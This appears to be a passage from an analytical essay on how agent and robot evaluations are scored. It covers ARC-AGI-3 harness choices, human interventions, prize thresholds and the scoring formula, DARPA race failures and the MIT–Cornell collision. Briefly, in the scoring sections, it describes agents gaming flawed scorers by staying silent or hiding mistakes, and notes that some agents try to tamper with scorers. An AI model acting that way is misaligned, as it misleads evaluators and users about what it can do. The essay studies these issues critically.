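In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official program put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. After every move, the program discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the program also deleted the oldest entries.

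OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it grows too long. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it produced fell to about a sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from hidden games.

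François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that evaluators should still exclude harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder notes that in doing so he effectively conceded that the official score had understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Chollet also acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models could make the comparison unequal.

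### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which written notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize published a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

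| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two widely known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the harness makes a difference of about 36 percentage points.

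The argument for the Standard harness is that it treats all models alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games while deciding for itself what to write down. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW adds that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, not of the model OpenAI sells.

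Defenders of the Provider Adapter can argue that customers are able to build the same system, since OpenAI offers these features to everyone who uses its programming interface. TNW acknowledges this. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so discarding it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

The adapter is quite different from the Red Team's route editing. It improves the model's memory, but nobody has described it as containing advice on how to play. The 99.9% result is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well a customer's agent could play these games. The 62.7% result is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the foundation tested them through the same interface. The foundation's current policy is to report both kinds of result separately and name the harness.

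Other companies' harnesses further complicate the comparison. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The lower score is ARC Prize's result on the hidden games, but outsiders normally have only the public games, so the two scores are probably from different tests. The claim is still a reason not to attribute Astra's near-perfect score to the model alone.

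An agent can also make its own tools. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, and the model wrote programs, without human help, to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. But ARC Prize points out that its human testers had neither a scratch pad nor a way to run code, so it attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

### Stopping and refuelling a vehicle

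Once the desert race had started, the only signal people could send a vehicle was an emergency stop. DARPA had issued every team with a radio-controlled stop device, which the DARPA staff following each vehicle and the command centre could use if they saw danger. This exception to the ban on help was necessary because some vehicles weighed many tons and people were working along the course.

A stop signal can help a vehicle even though it gives no directions and was controlled by DARPA's staff rather than the teams. If staff stop a vehicle that is about to drive off a cliff, and it then continues from a safe position, the stop has saved it from a failure. An evaluator therefore has to separate stops caused by a vehicle's own mistake from stops for other reasons, such as another vehicle blocking the road.

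DARPA halted the truck TerraMax at sunset, about 80 miles into the course, to protect the people in the vehicle behind it. Officials let it continue the next day because they thought it could still meet the time limit, and it finished that day. TerraMax had spent the night in autonomous mode with its engine running to power the computers, and somebody had added five gallons of diesel.

DARPA called TerraMax's performance the first recorded case of a ground vehicle operating autonomously for more than 24 hours without human intervention, apart from refueling and the commands to stop and resume. These exceptions are openly stated, but the claim depends on them. Adding fuel is an intervention if the term covers any act that changes what a system can do. TerraMax also stood still for much of those 24 hours, so the result shows that its computers could keep running, but it doesn't show that the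 vehicle could drive for a day.

The five gallons of diesel added to TerraMax matter little in a test of whether it could follow a desert road. Refueling gave the truck no information about the route, and it had burned fuel overnight because DARPA had stopped it. In a test of whether a vehicle could supply itself on a long mission, the same refueling would have invalidated the result. TerraMax exceeded the ten-hour limit anyway, so the fuel did not affect the prize.

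For a software agent, the evaluator can enforce the ban on human help by running the program without its developer. To verify an open-source entry for its leaderboard, the ARC Prize Foundation opens the developer's notebook on Kaggle, replaces the tasks with hidden ones and runs the program. According to the foundation, the program must finish within 12 hours, and it may be rejected if somebody has to troubleshoot it by hand. The foundation also reads the code to check that it calls no unknown outside services, because a program could use one to send the tasks to a person and submit the replies as its own.

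Evaluators can't inspect a commercial model this way when it runs on its developer's computers. The foundation does not enable tools for such models by default, but *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might use its own tools behind the company's interface, where the evaluator can't see them.

### Making help expensive

A complete ban on human help does not suit work in which people and robots are meant to cooperate. DARPA's Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015, let people operate the robots remotely. DARPA disrupted the data connection during part of the course to slow robots whose operators controlled every movement. In the 2013 trials, a robot could earn an extra point for completing a task without physical intervention. In the final, a team that had to intervene physically lost ten minutes of its one-hour run.

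Such a penalty gives teams a reason to consider when to help. A team should accept a ten-minute penalty if its stuck robot would need 15 minutes to free itself, but wait if the robot would need only five. The final score therefore depends partly on the team's judgement, and two robots with the same score may have needed very different amounts of help.

The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, limited the number of helpers instead. Teams sent groups of robots into tunnels and caves to find objects and report their positions. Only one person per team could supervise the robots, and that person could reach a robot only while the communication link worked. One person cannot steer a group of robots at once, so the robots had to do much of the exploring on their own.

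Organisers can also put remote-controlled and autonomous robots in the same race and adjust their times. At a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing in April 2026, they multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. A remote-controlled robot finished first in just over 48 minutes, but its adjusted time was about 58 minutes, so an autonomous robot that took about 50 minutes won. Under this rule, remote control improves a robot's adjusted time only if it shortens the run by more than a sixth. A smaller multiplier, such as 1.03, would have reversed the result.

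### Counting interventions on public roads

When California began to regulate tests of self-driving cars in 2014, it instead required companies that tested cars with a safety driver to report disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because its technology has failed, or when the driver has to take control for safety.

People often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement, even though the companies drove on different roads. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will usually have fewer disengagements than one that tests in the centre of San Francisco, even with identical software. Safety drivers also differ in how long they wait before taking over. A company that tells its drivers to be cautious will report more disengagements, although its tests may be safer. The counts were more useful for tracking one company over time, as long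 as it kept the same roads and instructions.

Robotaxis without a driver on board can still receive remote help. For example, when a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and gives advice. The software then decides how to use the answer. Such advice is an intervention under the strict rule against help, but it would not count as a disengagement, because nobody takes manual control.

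The New York Times reported in November 2023 that workers at Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors, intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, who ran the company, said that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The first figure measures how often the cars got help, while the second measures the share of time they were getting it. If a car averages 15 mph and gets help every 4 miles, it gets help about every 16 minutes. If each case lasts 30 seconds, the car is getting help about 3% of the time. An evaluator would need to report how often people helped, how long they took and what they did, since confirming that a lane is open requires much less of a worker than planning a way around an accident.

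### Choosing and repairing the results

After a run, people can improve a result without touching the system by choosing which attempt to count. DARPA's qualifying event for the 2005 race shows how large the effect can be. Each of the 43 teams had at least three chances to drive a 2.5-mile test course. According to DARPA, 23 teams finished at least one run, but only five completed all three. Counting each team's best run therefore gives a success rate of 53%, while requiring success on all three gives 12%. The teams also repaired their vehicles between runs, which was allowed, so a later success did not always come from the same machine in the same condition.

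Having a person choose the best attempt is especially helpful when the agent can't tell which one is right. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, and a person looks through five and picks a correct one whenever there is one. The person will get a correct result about 83% of the time. If the agent had to submit one of the five without knowing which was best, it would succeed only 30% of the time, so the difference comes from the person's ability to recognise a good answer. To exclude this help, an evaluator can require the agent to submit a single final result, but allow it as many private attempts as its budget permits.

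Astra's two headline scores also involved a choice, since each was the best of six scores at different effort levels. With the Provider Adapter, this made little difference, because the six scores average 98.3%. With the Standard harness, the best score was 27.5 points above the score at no effort, though much of that gap may reflect a real benefit from thinking longer. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so nobody can tell how much of the variation was luck. Each run cost about $17,000 to $50,000.

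Publishing all the scores at least lets readers see the choice. TNW reports that OpenAI sent journalists an early version of its announcement with a score of 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.99%, slightly more than the 99.9% that the foundation lists for high effort. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation for such late changes, saying that developers are often still adjusting the model and the harness in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

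People can also repair the agent's work. Suppose a coding agent writes 400 lines and leaves out one, so the program doesn't start. An engineer adds the line, and all the tests pass. The agent did most of the work, but it would have failed without someone who knew which line was missing. The evaluator can prevent this by copying the files as soon as the run ends and scoring only that copy.

In everyday work, few people keep such records. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents might still have completed some of these tasks alone, since somebody may have stepped in only to save time or to change the request. In this figure, a one-sentence clarification also counts the same as an hour of repairs. To learn how many of the tasks the agents could have completed alone, OpenAI would have to repeat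 them without anyone stepping in.

### Why test without help if people will be there?

The OpenAI figure supports an objection to banning help. If most agents work with people, a test without people measures something that few users want. It can also reward the wrong design. For example, agent A might complete 60 of 100 tasks alone and hide its mistakes in the other 40. Agent B completes 50 alone, but in another 40 it notices that something is unclear and asks a question that takes a minute to answer. If help is banned, A wins by 60 to 50. For a user who can spare 40 minutes, B is much better, because it completes 90 tasks and A's mistakes might take days to find.

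The case for banning help is that it is hard to standardise. An experienced engineer might answer B's questions in a minute, while a beginner's answers might make matters worse, so two evaluators with different helpers can get different scores for the same agent. A run without help avoids this problem and provides a baseline for measuring what help adds. In the example, B scores 50 without help and 90 with one-minute answers, and the 90 alone would not show whether B could be left unattended overnight.

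The ban is therefore most useful for testing agents that will work unattended. For other agents, it is most useful when the results are compared with those of a second test that allows help. In that second test, the evaluator can give every agent the same kind of helper, limit what the helper may do, and record how many minutes the helper spends. This costs more than an unsupervised test, because someone has to be available for every run. The agent must also be able to ask for help, which many benchmarks don't allow.

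## What does a fixed reward change?

A reward can be the money an organiser promises to developers or the points a scoring rule gives an agent. Suppose a town offers a $100,000 prize to any company whose delivery robot earns eight of the ten points on a hidden street. If the town fixes the prize and the scoring rule in advance, it can't adjust them to suit a result. But it also can't correct them if the prize attracts the wrong robots or the rule gives points for the wrong things.

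### Paying for a threshold or for the best entrant

The town's eight points are a prize threshold, a level of performance at which the organiser pays regardless of how the rivals perform. If the best robot finds only two doors, the town keeps its money. If the town had promised the money to the highest scorer instead, two doors could be enough to win.

DARPA's desert races combined these conditions by awarding the prize to the fastest vehicle that finished within ten hours. No vehicle finished in 2004, so DARPA paid nothing. If the prize had gone to the best entrant whether or not it finished, the Red Team would have won $1 million for covering 7.4 of 142 miles. In 2005 four vehicles finished in time, and DARPA gave the whole $2 million to Stanford, whose vehicle was the fastest. The Red Team's Sandstorm, about 11 minutes slower, won nothing.

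The ranking also affects how much risk a team should take. Suppose a team can install either a careful program, with an 80% chance of finishing in nine hours, or a fast one, with a 50% chance of finishing in under seven. If DARPA paid every team that finished within ten hours, the careful program would be the better choice. But if only the fastest team is paid and a rival is likely to finish in seven hours, the careful program will almost never win, so the team should choose the fast one despite its higher risk of failure. An organiser who mainly wants reliable vehicles should therefore be wary of paying only the fastest.

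A threshold has a different weakness. A tiny gap in performance can decide whether the organiser pays. An agent that solves 83% of all tasks of some kind has about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 85% on a sample of 100. If many such agents enter, the organiser may well pay one that passed by luck.

Both kinds of prize shift the cost of failure to the entrants. DARPA's February 2003 draft *Rules* required teams to pay to develop and insure their vehicles, and promised them only the prize. DARPA still had to pay for the event, and in 2005 the prize was only about a fifth of its total spending of $9.8 million.

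The ARC Prize Foundation started with a threshold and has since changed the terms for one of its benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2024* and its successor in 2025 reserved the grand prize for an entry that solved 85% of the hidden puzzles. Nobody came close, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The 2026 competition has a separate grand prize for each of two benchmarks:

| Competition | Who gets the grand prize | Outcome |
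|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | An entry that reaches 85% | Best entry 53.5%, prize unpaid |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | An entry that reaches 85% | Best entry 24%, prize unpaid |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | The top scorer | Results due 4 December 2026 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | The first eligible agent to score 100% | Results due 4 December 2026 |

ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so the drop from 53.5% to 24% does not mean that entrants got worse. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* still gives 85% as the objective for 2026. But because this is the contest's last year, the organisers will pay the grand prize to the top scorer whatever the score. Winning it will therefore no longer show that a program has reached 85%.

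ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rewards both reaching a fixed score and ranking well. It offers $700,000 for a score of 100% and carries the money over to the next competition if nobody wins it. Another $150,000 is guaranteed, with $75,000 going to the five best entries and $75,000 to the leaders at two interim deadlines. The guaranteed prizes give teams a reason to enter even if they think they can't reach 100%.

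### What an unpaid prize shows

DARPA's unpaid $1 million prize shows that none of the 13 vehicles that took part could finish that course on that day. It was poor evidence of what was possible, since four vehicles finished another desert course within the same time limit 19 months later.

DARPA called the 2004 race a success anyway, because two of its three goals were to bring new people into the field. It cited more than 450 television segments and more than 200 e-mails from people interested in the next race. The applications are better evidence, because applying takes more commitment than sending an e-mail. They rose from 106 for the first race to 195 for the second, of which DARPA counted 160 as coming from new teams. But DARPA had also doubled the prize, so the first race may not explain the whole increase.

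An unpaid prize is also no evidence of what people who were not allowed to compete could have done. In 2004 DARPA excluded federal government organisations and barred teams from using federal money to prepare. These rules suited its aim of finding new talent, but the result therefore did not measure what government laboratories could do.

ARC Prize allows no internet access during the competition's evaluation, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,000, or about $470 per game, according to ARC Prize, but the model could not have entered the competition whatever its score. If the $700,000 remains unpaid in December, that will therefore be little evidence of what the best commercial models can do.

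The entrants run much smaller models. In the first interim round, which ended on 30 June 2026, Tufa Labs won with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model the team ran locally. The second- and third-placed entries both used Gemma-4-31B. ARC Prize paid the three teams $37,500 in total but gave no scores when it announced the winners, so the payment shows only that theirs were the best eligible entries.

Cutting the internet connection keeps the private games secret and prevents outside help. A compute limit stops a team from winning by spending more, and it rewards methods that others can afford. The best program of 2025 cost only $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The prize therefore measures what an open program can do cheaply, which is useful to know but different from what AI systems can do without these restrictions.

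Open code lets other people check and reuse the winning methods. But teams must publish their code before they receive their official private scores, so a company with a valuable secret would have to reveal it without knowing whether it had won. The interim prizes also pay teams to publish while the competition is still running. ARC Prize encouraged newcomers to copy one of the winning entries and improve it. A leading team must then decide whether $25,000 in June is worth showing its method to rivals competing for the $40,000 first prize in the final ranking.

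Organisers also keep some control over the terms of a fixed reward. The 2003 draft gave DARPA the right to change its rules at any time, and ARC Prize awards its prizes at its "sole discretion" and may give more or fewer than announced. In 2025 it added five runners-up to its prizes for research papers because so many submissions were good. Such clauses let an organiser reject an entry that exploits an oversight in the rules, but entrants have to trust the organiser's judgement.

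### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

Human judges do not decide an agent's score on ARC-AGI-3. A formula does, and it rewards completing levels in few moves. Each game consists of several levels of increasing difficulty. If people need *h* moves for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

level score = (*h* / *a*)².

An agent that needs 20 moves where the human baseline is 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the designers considered too much for such an inefficient solution. The approach comes from robotics, where researchers score navigation by whether a robot reaches its goal and how direct its path is.

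Only moves that affect the game count toward the score. An agent may reason for hours or run thousands of simulations between two moves without lowering its score, whereas the people who set the baseline had to stop after 30 minutes.

The scorer then averages the levels, weighting each by its level number. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 15. Early levels count less because they serve as tutorials and an agent may pass them by luck. Random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 attempts.

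An agent that solves levels 1 to 3 of five and then gets stuck can earn at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, however efficiently it plays. If it takes twice as many moves as a human on each of the three levels, it earns a quarter of that maximum, or 10%.

*ARC-AGI-3* uses five levels in its formula but requires at least six in every game, and the public games have six to ten. Solving the first three levels perfectly is therefore worth at most 29% in a six-level game and 11% in a ten-level one.

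The total is the plain average of all game scores. Very different performances can produce the same total. Astra's 62.7% could come from solving every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or from matching that baseline but failing to complete levels worth 37% of the weight.

### Unusually short and unusually long solutions

An agent that finds a flaw in a game might finish a 20-move level in two moves. Without a limit, the formula would give it (20/2)² = 100 times the normal full score, and this one level would outweigh the rest of the game. The scorer therefore caps the score for each level.

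ARC Prize raised the limit from its original 100% to 115%. The formula in the paper limits the ratio before squaring it, which made no difference at 100% but would allow a level score of 1.15² = 132% under the new limit. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, states that a level can earn at most 1.15, so the limit applies after squaring. An agent reaches this limit with about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and using even fewer moves doesn't raise the level score.

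The extra 15% can make up for a weaker level. For example, an agent might score 115% on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, then score 83% on the last by taking 11 moves where the baseline is 10. The weighted average is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.83)/15, or about 104%, which the scorer reduces to 100% for the game. Under the old limit, the same agent would have scored 94%.

This also changes what a perfect score means. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that an AI scoring 100% has matched or beaten the human baseline on every level of every game. The agent in this example scored 100% even though it fell below the human baseline on at least one level. A score of 100% still requires an agent to complete every level.

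The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that finishes exactly at the limit earns (1/5)² = 4% for the level, so an agent stopped there loses less than 4% of the level's value. An agent stopped on level 2 may lose more if it would have gone on to solve later levels, which are worth more. In the documentation's example, an agent takes 100 moves against a human's 10 and earns 1%. In an official test with this limit, it would have to stop after 50 moves and would earn nothing.

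### What counts as human performance

The formula depends on *h*, which the foundation redefined after the benchmark's release in March 2026. At first *h* was the second-lowest number of moves among the people who tried a level. It is now the median number of moves among those who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the scorer uses the higher of the two middle values. *ARC-AGI-3* contains both definitions, one in its section on scoring and the other in its section on human performance, but the documentation uses only the median.

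Suppose four people complete a level in 10, 12, 20 and 40 moves. The old baseline is 12 and the new one is 20. An agent that needs 24 moves would score 25% under the old rule and 69% under the new one.

ARC Prize made the changes for two reasons. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and an unlucky choice ruled out the shortest solution. Comparing everyone with the second-best player therefore rewarded luck. Also, because the old rules limited each level's score to 100%, someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on all levels but one and still score below 100% overall.

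Both reasons are sensible, but the foundation found them by looking at results after it had published the first official scores. It estimated that the changes would raise both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point. That is a small change to a score of 30%, but all the leading models scored below 1% at the time, so their ranking was unreliable under either rule.

In the same set of updates, ARC Prize also listed new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, so people comparing older and newer public scores need to check the game versions as well as the formula.

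Web forum commenter momom2 made a broader objection in *momom2's shortform*, calling the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games while AI scores less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to produce the result. momom2 argued that the rule guarantees high human scores, punishes anything below them and cannot measure performance above the human level, so it is close to a yes-or-no test.

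The objection to the comparison is justified because "100%" means that at least two people completed each game, while "less than 1%" is an average that also depends on the number of moves. ARC Prize's published results for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 human attempts, or 42%. The hidden games are harder, so a typical person would score well below 100% on them. AI models were still far behind people in March, but the two headline figures exaggerated the difference.

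The designers openly stated that they selected games people could solve, so the charge of p-hacking goes too far. Opus 5 and Astra received intermediate scores, so the rule isn't close to a yes-or-no test either. It doesn't show how far an agent exceeds the human baseline, which is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure how far AI lags behind people.

### When the rule itself is wrong

ARC-AGI-3's formula rewards something close to what its designers wanted, but some other scoring rules contain plain mistakes. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025), a list of checks for people who build agent tests, cites a benchmark that counted empty answers as successes. It says faults in benchmarks can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that succeeds at 20% of its tasks might appear to succeed at 40%.

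An empty answer can pass some tasks. Suppose a customer-service test has 100 tasks, and in 20 of them the customer asks for something that company policy forbids. The agent should refuse and explain why, but the scorer checks only that the database has not changed, so an agent that writes nothing passes all 20.

Agent A completes 35 of the permitted requests and correctly refuses five of the 20 forbidden ones, but wrongly grants the other 15. It scores 40. Agent B completes 25 permitted requests and falls silent whenever a task looks difficult, including in all 20 forbidden cases. It scores 45, although it handled only 25 customers, because the evaluator counts silence in a forbidden case as a correct refusal. The evaluator applied the same rule to both agents, but this mistake raised only Agent B's score.

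Once a scoring rule is public and fixed, developers can also train their agents to score well under it. They can do this without tampering with the scorer, though some agents do try to tamper with it. The developers of agent A might notice that staying silent improves its score and train it to answer less often. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt contains an instruction to win and no mention of saving moves, but developers can read the scoring formula and train their models to plan longer and move less. This incentive is mostly harmless, because careful planning is one of the abilities the designers want to measure. The formula would be less suitable for choosing an agent that must respond within seconds.

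One defence is to leave room for judgement. In its 2003 draft, DARPA foresaw a huge vehicle that would drive in a straight line and crush everything in its way. Such a vehicle could have met the time limit without showing any of the abilities DARPA wanted, so the draft excluded vehicles that did not behave intelligently, and somebody would have had to decide which ones those were. By 2005 the rules also limited vehicles to 20 tons, which anyone can check with a scale. A weight limit leaves less room for favouritism, but a 19-ton vehicle could still crush a fence, so DARPA also needed its rule against damaging the surroundings.

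In a competition with a large prize, keeping a flawed rule until the round ends is usually better, because any correction made after the organisers have seen the entries will favour somebody. Evaluators running a research benchmark can change a rule more freely, since they can publish old and new scores side by side. They should save the complete record of each run, including the number of moves, so that others can apply the new rule to old results.

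Even a complete record of a run may not show how the agent would have done under a different human baseline. If the baseline rises from 12 moves to 20 and the cut-off rises in proportion, an agent that had to stop after 60 moves would now have 100. It might have solved the level on its 80th move and gone on to the next, but the evaluator would have to run the test again to find out.

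## How do vehicles and robots fail in these tests?

After the 2004 desert race, DARPA published a short account of what ended each vehicle's run. Fifteen teams had qualified, but two withdrew before the start. The other 13 vehicles failed for very different reasons, only some of them related to the hidden route.

### What stopped the vehicles in 2004

DARPA's account describes events, not causes, so sorting the failures takes some interpretation.

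| Likely type of failure | Vehicle | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | TerraMax | 1.2 miles | Backed away from bushes several times, then could not go on |
| Terrain and control | Red Team | 7.4 miles | Veered off a mountain switchback and got caught on a berm (a bank of earth) |
| | SciAutonics II | 6.7 miles | Drove into an embankment and got stuck |
| | Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 miles | Got stuck on a football-sized rock after DARPA had paused it |
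| | Golem Group | 5.2 miles | Stopped on a steep hill with too little throttle |
| | ENSCO | 0.2 miles | Flipped over at its first 90-degree turn |
| Failure to recover | Caltech | 1.3 miles | Left the course through a fence and could not get back through it |
| | SciAutonics I | 0.75 miles | Left the route and stood still for 90 minutes |
| Hardware | Virginia Tech | Start area | Brakes locked |
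| Unclear | CIMAR | 0.45 miles | Got tangled in wire |
| | Axion Racing | Start area | Circled the wrong way |
| | CajunBot | Start area | Brushed a wall on its way out |
| | Palos Verdes High School | Start area | Hit a wall |

TerraMax's sensors detected real bushes, but the truck mistakenly backed away from them even though they stood near the road, not on it. The truck corrected itself several times, and DARPA does not explain why it eventually failed to do so.

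Caltech's vehicle and SciAutonics I might have continued if they had found a way back to the route. SciAutonics I spent an hour and a half searching for the route with its sensors but never moved. Someone with a remote control might have quickly put either vehicle back on the road, as the engineer did with the delivery robot, so the ban on help greatly affected both results.

The categories overlap. DARPA listed the Red Team's Sandstorm as veering off course, while *Scientific American*, which DARPA later quoted, reported that it took a hairpin turn a little too fast. The team had adjusted the planned speeds before the start, so the fault could have been in the plan, the vehicle's estimate of its position or its steering. Virginia Tech's locked brakes look like a hardware fault, but a wrong software command can also lock brakes. It is unclear whether CIMAR's vehicle failed to detect the wire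 or detected it and drove on.

The evaluator, DARPA, may have contributed to one failure when it paused Digital Auto Drive's vehicle to let a wrecker pass. When the vehicle started again, it got stuck on a rock. It might have rolled over the rock if it had kept its momentum, or it might have got stuck anyway.

Hiding the route made no difference to the four vehicles that failed in the start area. Their failures were not very surprising. Only eight of the 21 teams at the qualifying event had finished its 1.4-mile course, so at least seven of the 15 teams that qualified had never completed it.

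All 13 failures were easy to see. Each affected a single vehicle and ended its run, usually near where something had gone wrong. DARPA could therefore describe most of them in one sentence, even when it could not explain them.

### Was the 2005 race a contest of software?

In its report on the second race, DARPA judged that all the vehicles were mechanically able to finish at a relatively high speed, and that the competition was "in large measure a software race". The report lists how far each of the 23 vehicles got, but not why 18 of them stopped, so the list can't confirm the judgement.

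Fourteen of the 18 vehicles that failed stopped within the first 30 miles, and none stopped after mile 81. All five vehicles that reached the steep descent at Beer Bottle Pass, near the end of the route, got through it. Most of the others failed on stretches that should have been easier. This could mean that their software was unreliable on ordinary desert roads, but mechanical breakdowns can also happen anywhere. Virginia Tech's two vehicles stopped after 39 and 44 miles, perhaps because they shared a fault, because that part of the route was difficult, or by chance.

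DARPA also reports that vehicles that left the centre of the route often got stuck in soft sand or reached ground they couldn't cross. A small steering error could therefore end a run even if the vehicle was mechanically sound. This fits DARPA's judgement, though the sand would also have stopped a vehicle with a broken steering motor.

The same report contains evidence that hardware mattered. At the qualifying event, teams worked more than 12 hours a day to repair component failures and mechanical damage. Software may have caused some of that damage by driving a vehicle into an obstacle, but a vehicle capable of finishing can still break down on the day.

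Much like DARPA, Stanford's team had already argued in its technical paper that an ordinary off-road car could handle the terrain as long as the software kept it on the road and away from obstacles. Stanley, the team's modified Volkswagen, won the race, which supports the argument for that vehicle. The team had still prepared for technical faults by giving Stanley backup batteries and a switch box that let it turn individual components off and on again, a repair that would otherwise have needed a person.

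DARPA's judgement is therefore plausible for the vehicles that finished but unproven for the rest. To test it, DARPA would have had to record, for each stop, what went wrong first and why the vehicle could not recover.

### A collision at walking pace

The 2007 Urban Challenge added failures involving two vehicles. Robots collided or nearly collided seven times during the race. The best-documented case is a collision between MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs it from the logs of both vehicles. Members of both teams worked on the study.

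About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet and another car were trying to turn onto the same road. Skynet arrived first, started its turn, stopped, reversed and stopped again. Its software had drawn the lane by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight lines, which cut off part of the sharp bend. Concrete barriers took up much of the remaining space, so small measurement errors made the turn seem impossible. Then a nonexistent obstacle appeared in its map for about two seconds, and Skynet backed up one car length.

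Skynet's software responded to the blocked road by relaxing its rules step by step, ignoring first small obstacles and then the lane boundaries. It still found no path, and a rule meant to prevent endless reversing stopped it from backing up again, so it waited.

Meanwhile, Talos approached from behind. Its map showed the lane as three metres too wide, so Talos drove past the DARPA car that was following Skynet instead of queueing behind it. Talos's software treated an object as moving only if its speed exceeded 3 metres per second, because it could not reliably tell slower objects from parked ones, whose appearance also changes as the car drives past. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres per second, so the software treated it as a group of stationary objects. Talos planned a path around them and turned right, in front of Skynet, to line up with its new lane.

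As Talos was passing, Skynet's software found a workable path and the car drove forward. The software ignored Talos because it was outside the lane the software had drawn and not yet in front of Skynet. Skynet's side sensors could not measure speed, and it began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact. Talos's software detected that its path was blocked about half a second before the impact. Talos braked but kept steering along its last workable plan, which led it into Skynet.

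Neither car gave way because its software had not identified anything it needed to give way to. Both had only minor scrapes and went on to finish the race.

Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors and describe only one, the overly wide lane, as simply a bug. The others reflect difficult trade-offs. For example, if MIT had lowered the speed threshold, Talos would have braked more often for cars that did not exist. An earlier version of its software recognised vehicles directly. During a test in June 2007, it briefly lost track of a car and treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, so Talos drove out of turn. The team then switched to distinguishing only between stationary and moving objects, which prevented that error but contributed to the collision.

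Preparation for the qualifying event may also have contributed to the collision. One test there required the cars to merge quickly into their lane to avoid oncoming traffic, and the teams had tuned them to do so. The road where they collided was one-way, so merging quickly had no benefit. The developers had fitted the cars to a test whose conditions differed from those of the final; the cars had not learned this behavior themselves.

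Talos's weakness had shown up about an hour and a half earlier, when it mistook Team CarOLO's slow-moving car, Caroline, for a stationary object and collided with it. Caroline retired shortly afterwards. A test with parked cars and fast traffic would not have revealed the problem, since Talos could handle both. The test would have needed a car that stopped, started and crept forward, like a driver unsure of the way.

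People handle such situations by guessing what others will do. Earlier in the day, when DARPA had paused Skynet on the wrong side of the road, the driver of a DARPA car mounted the kerb rather than pass close in front of it, although there was enough room on the road. The human drivers in the race could not make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the front wheels to guess where the robots would go next.

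### Robots that could not get up

Robots with legs also have trouble with balance. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams competed in the 2015 final of DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which consisted of eight tasks. The robots had remote operators, so the results don't measure what the robots could do alone.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, combined voluntary reports from the teams with their own review of the videos. They found that most of the humanoid robots fell, and that none of the two-legged robots that fell got back up. They do not give the number of falls, so readers cannot calculate how often a robot fell per task or per hour.

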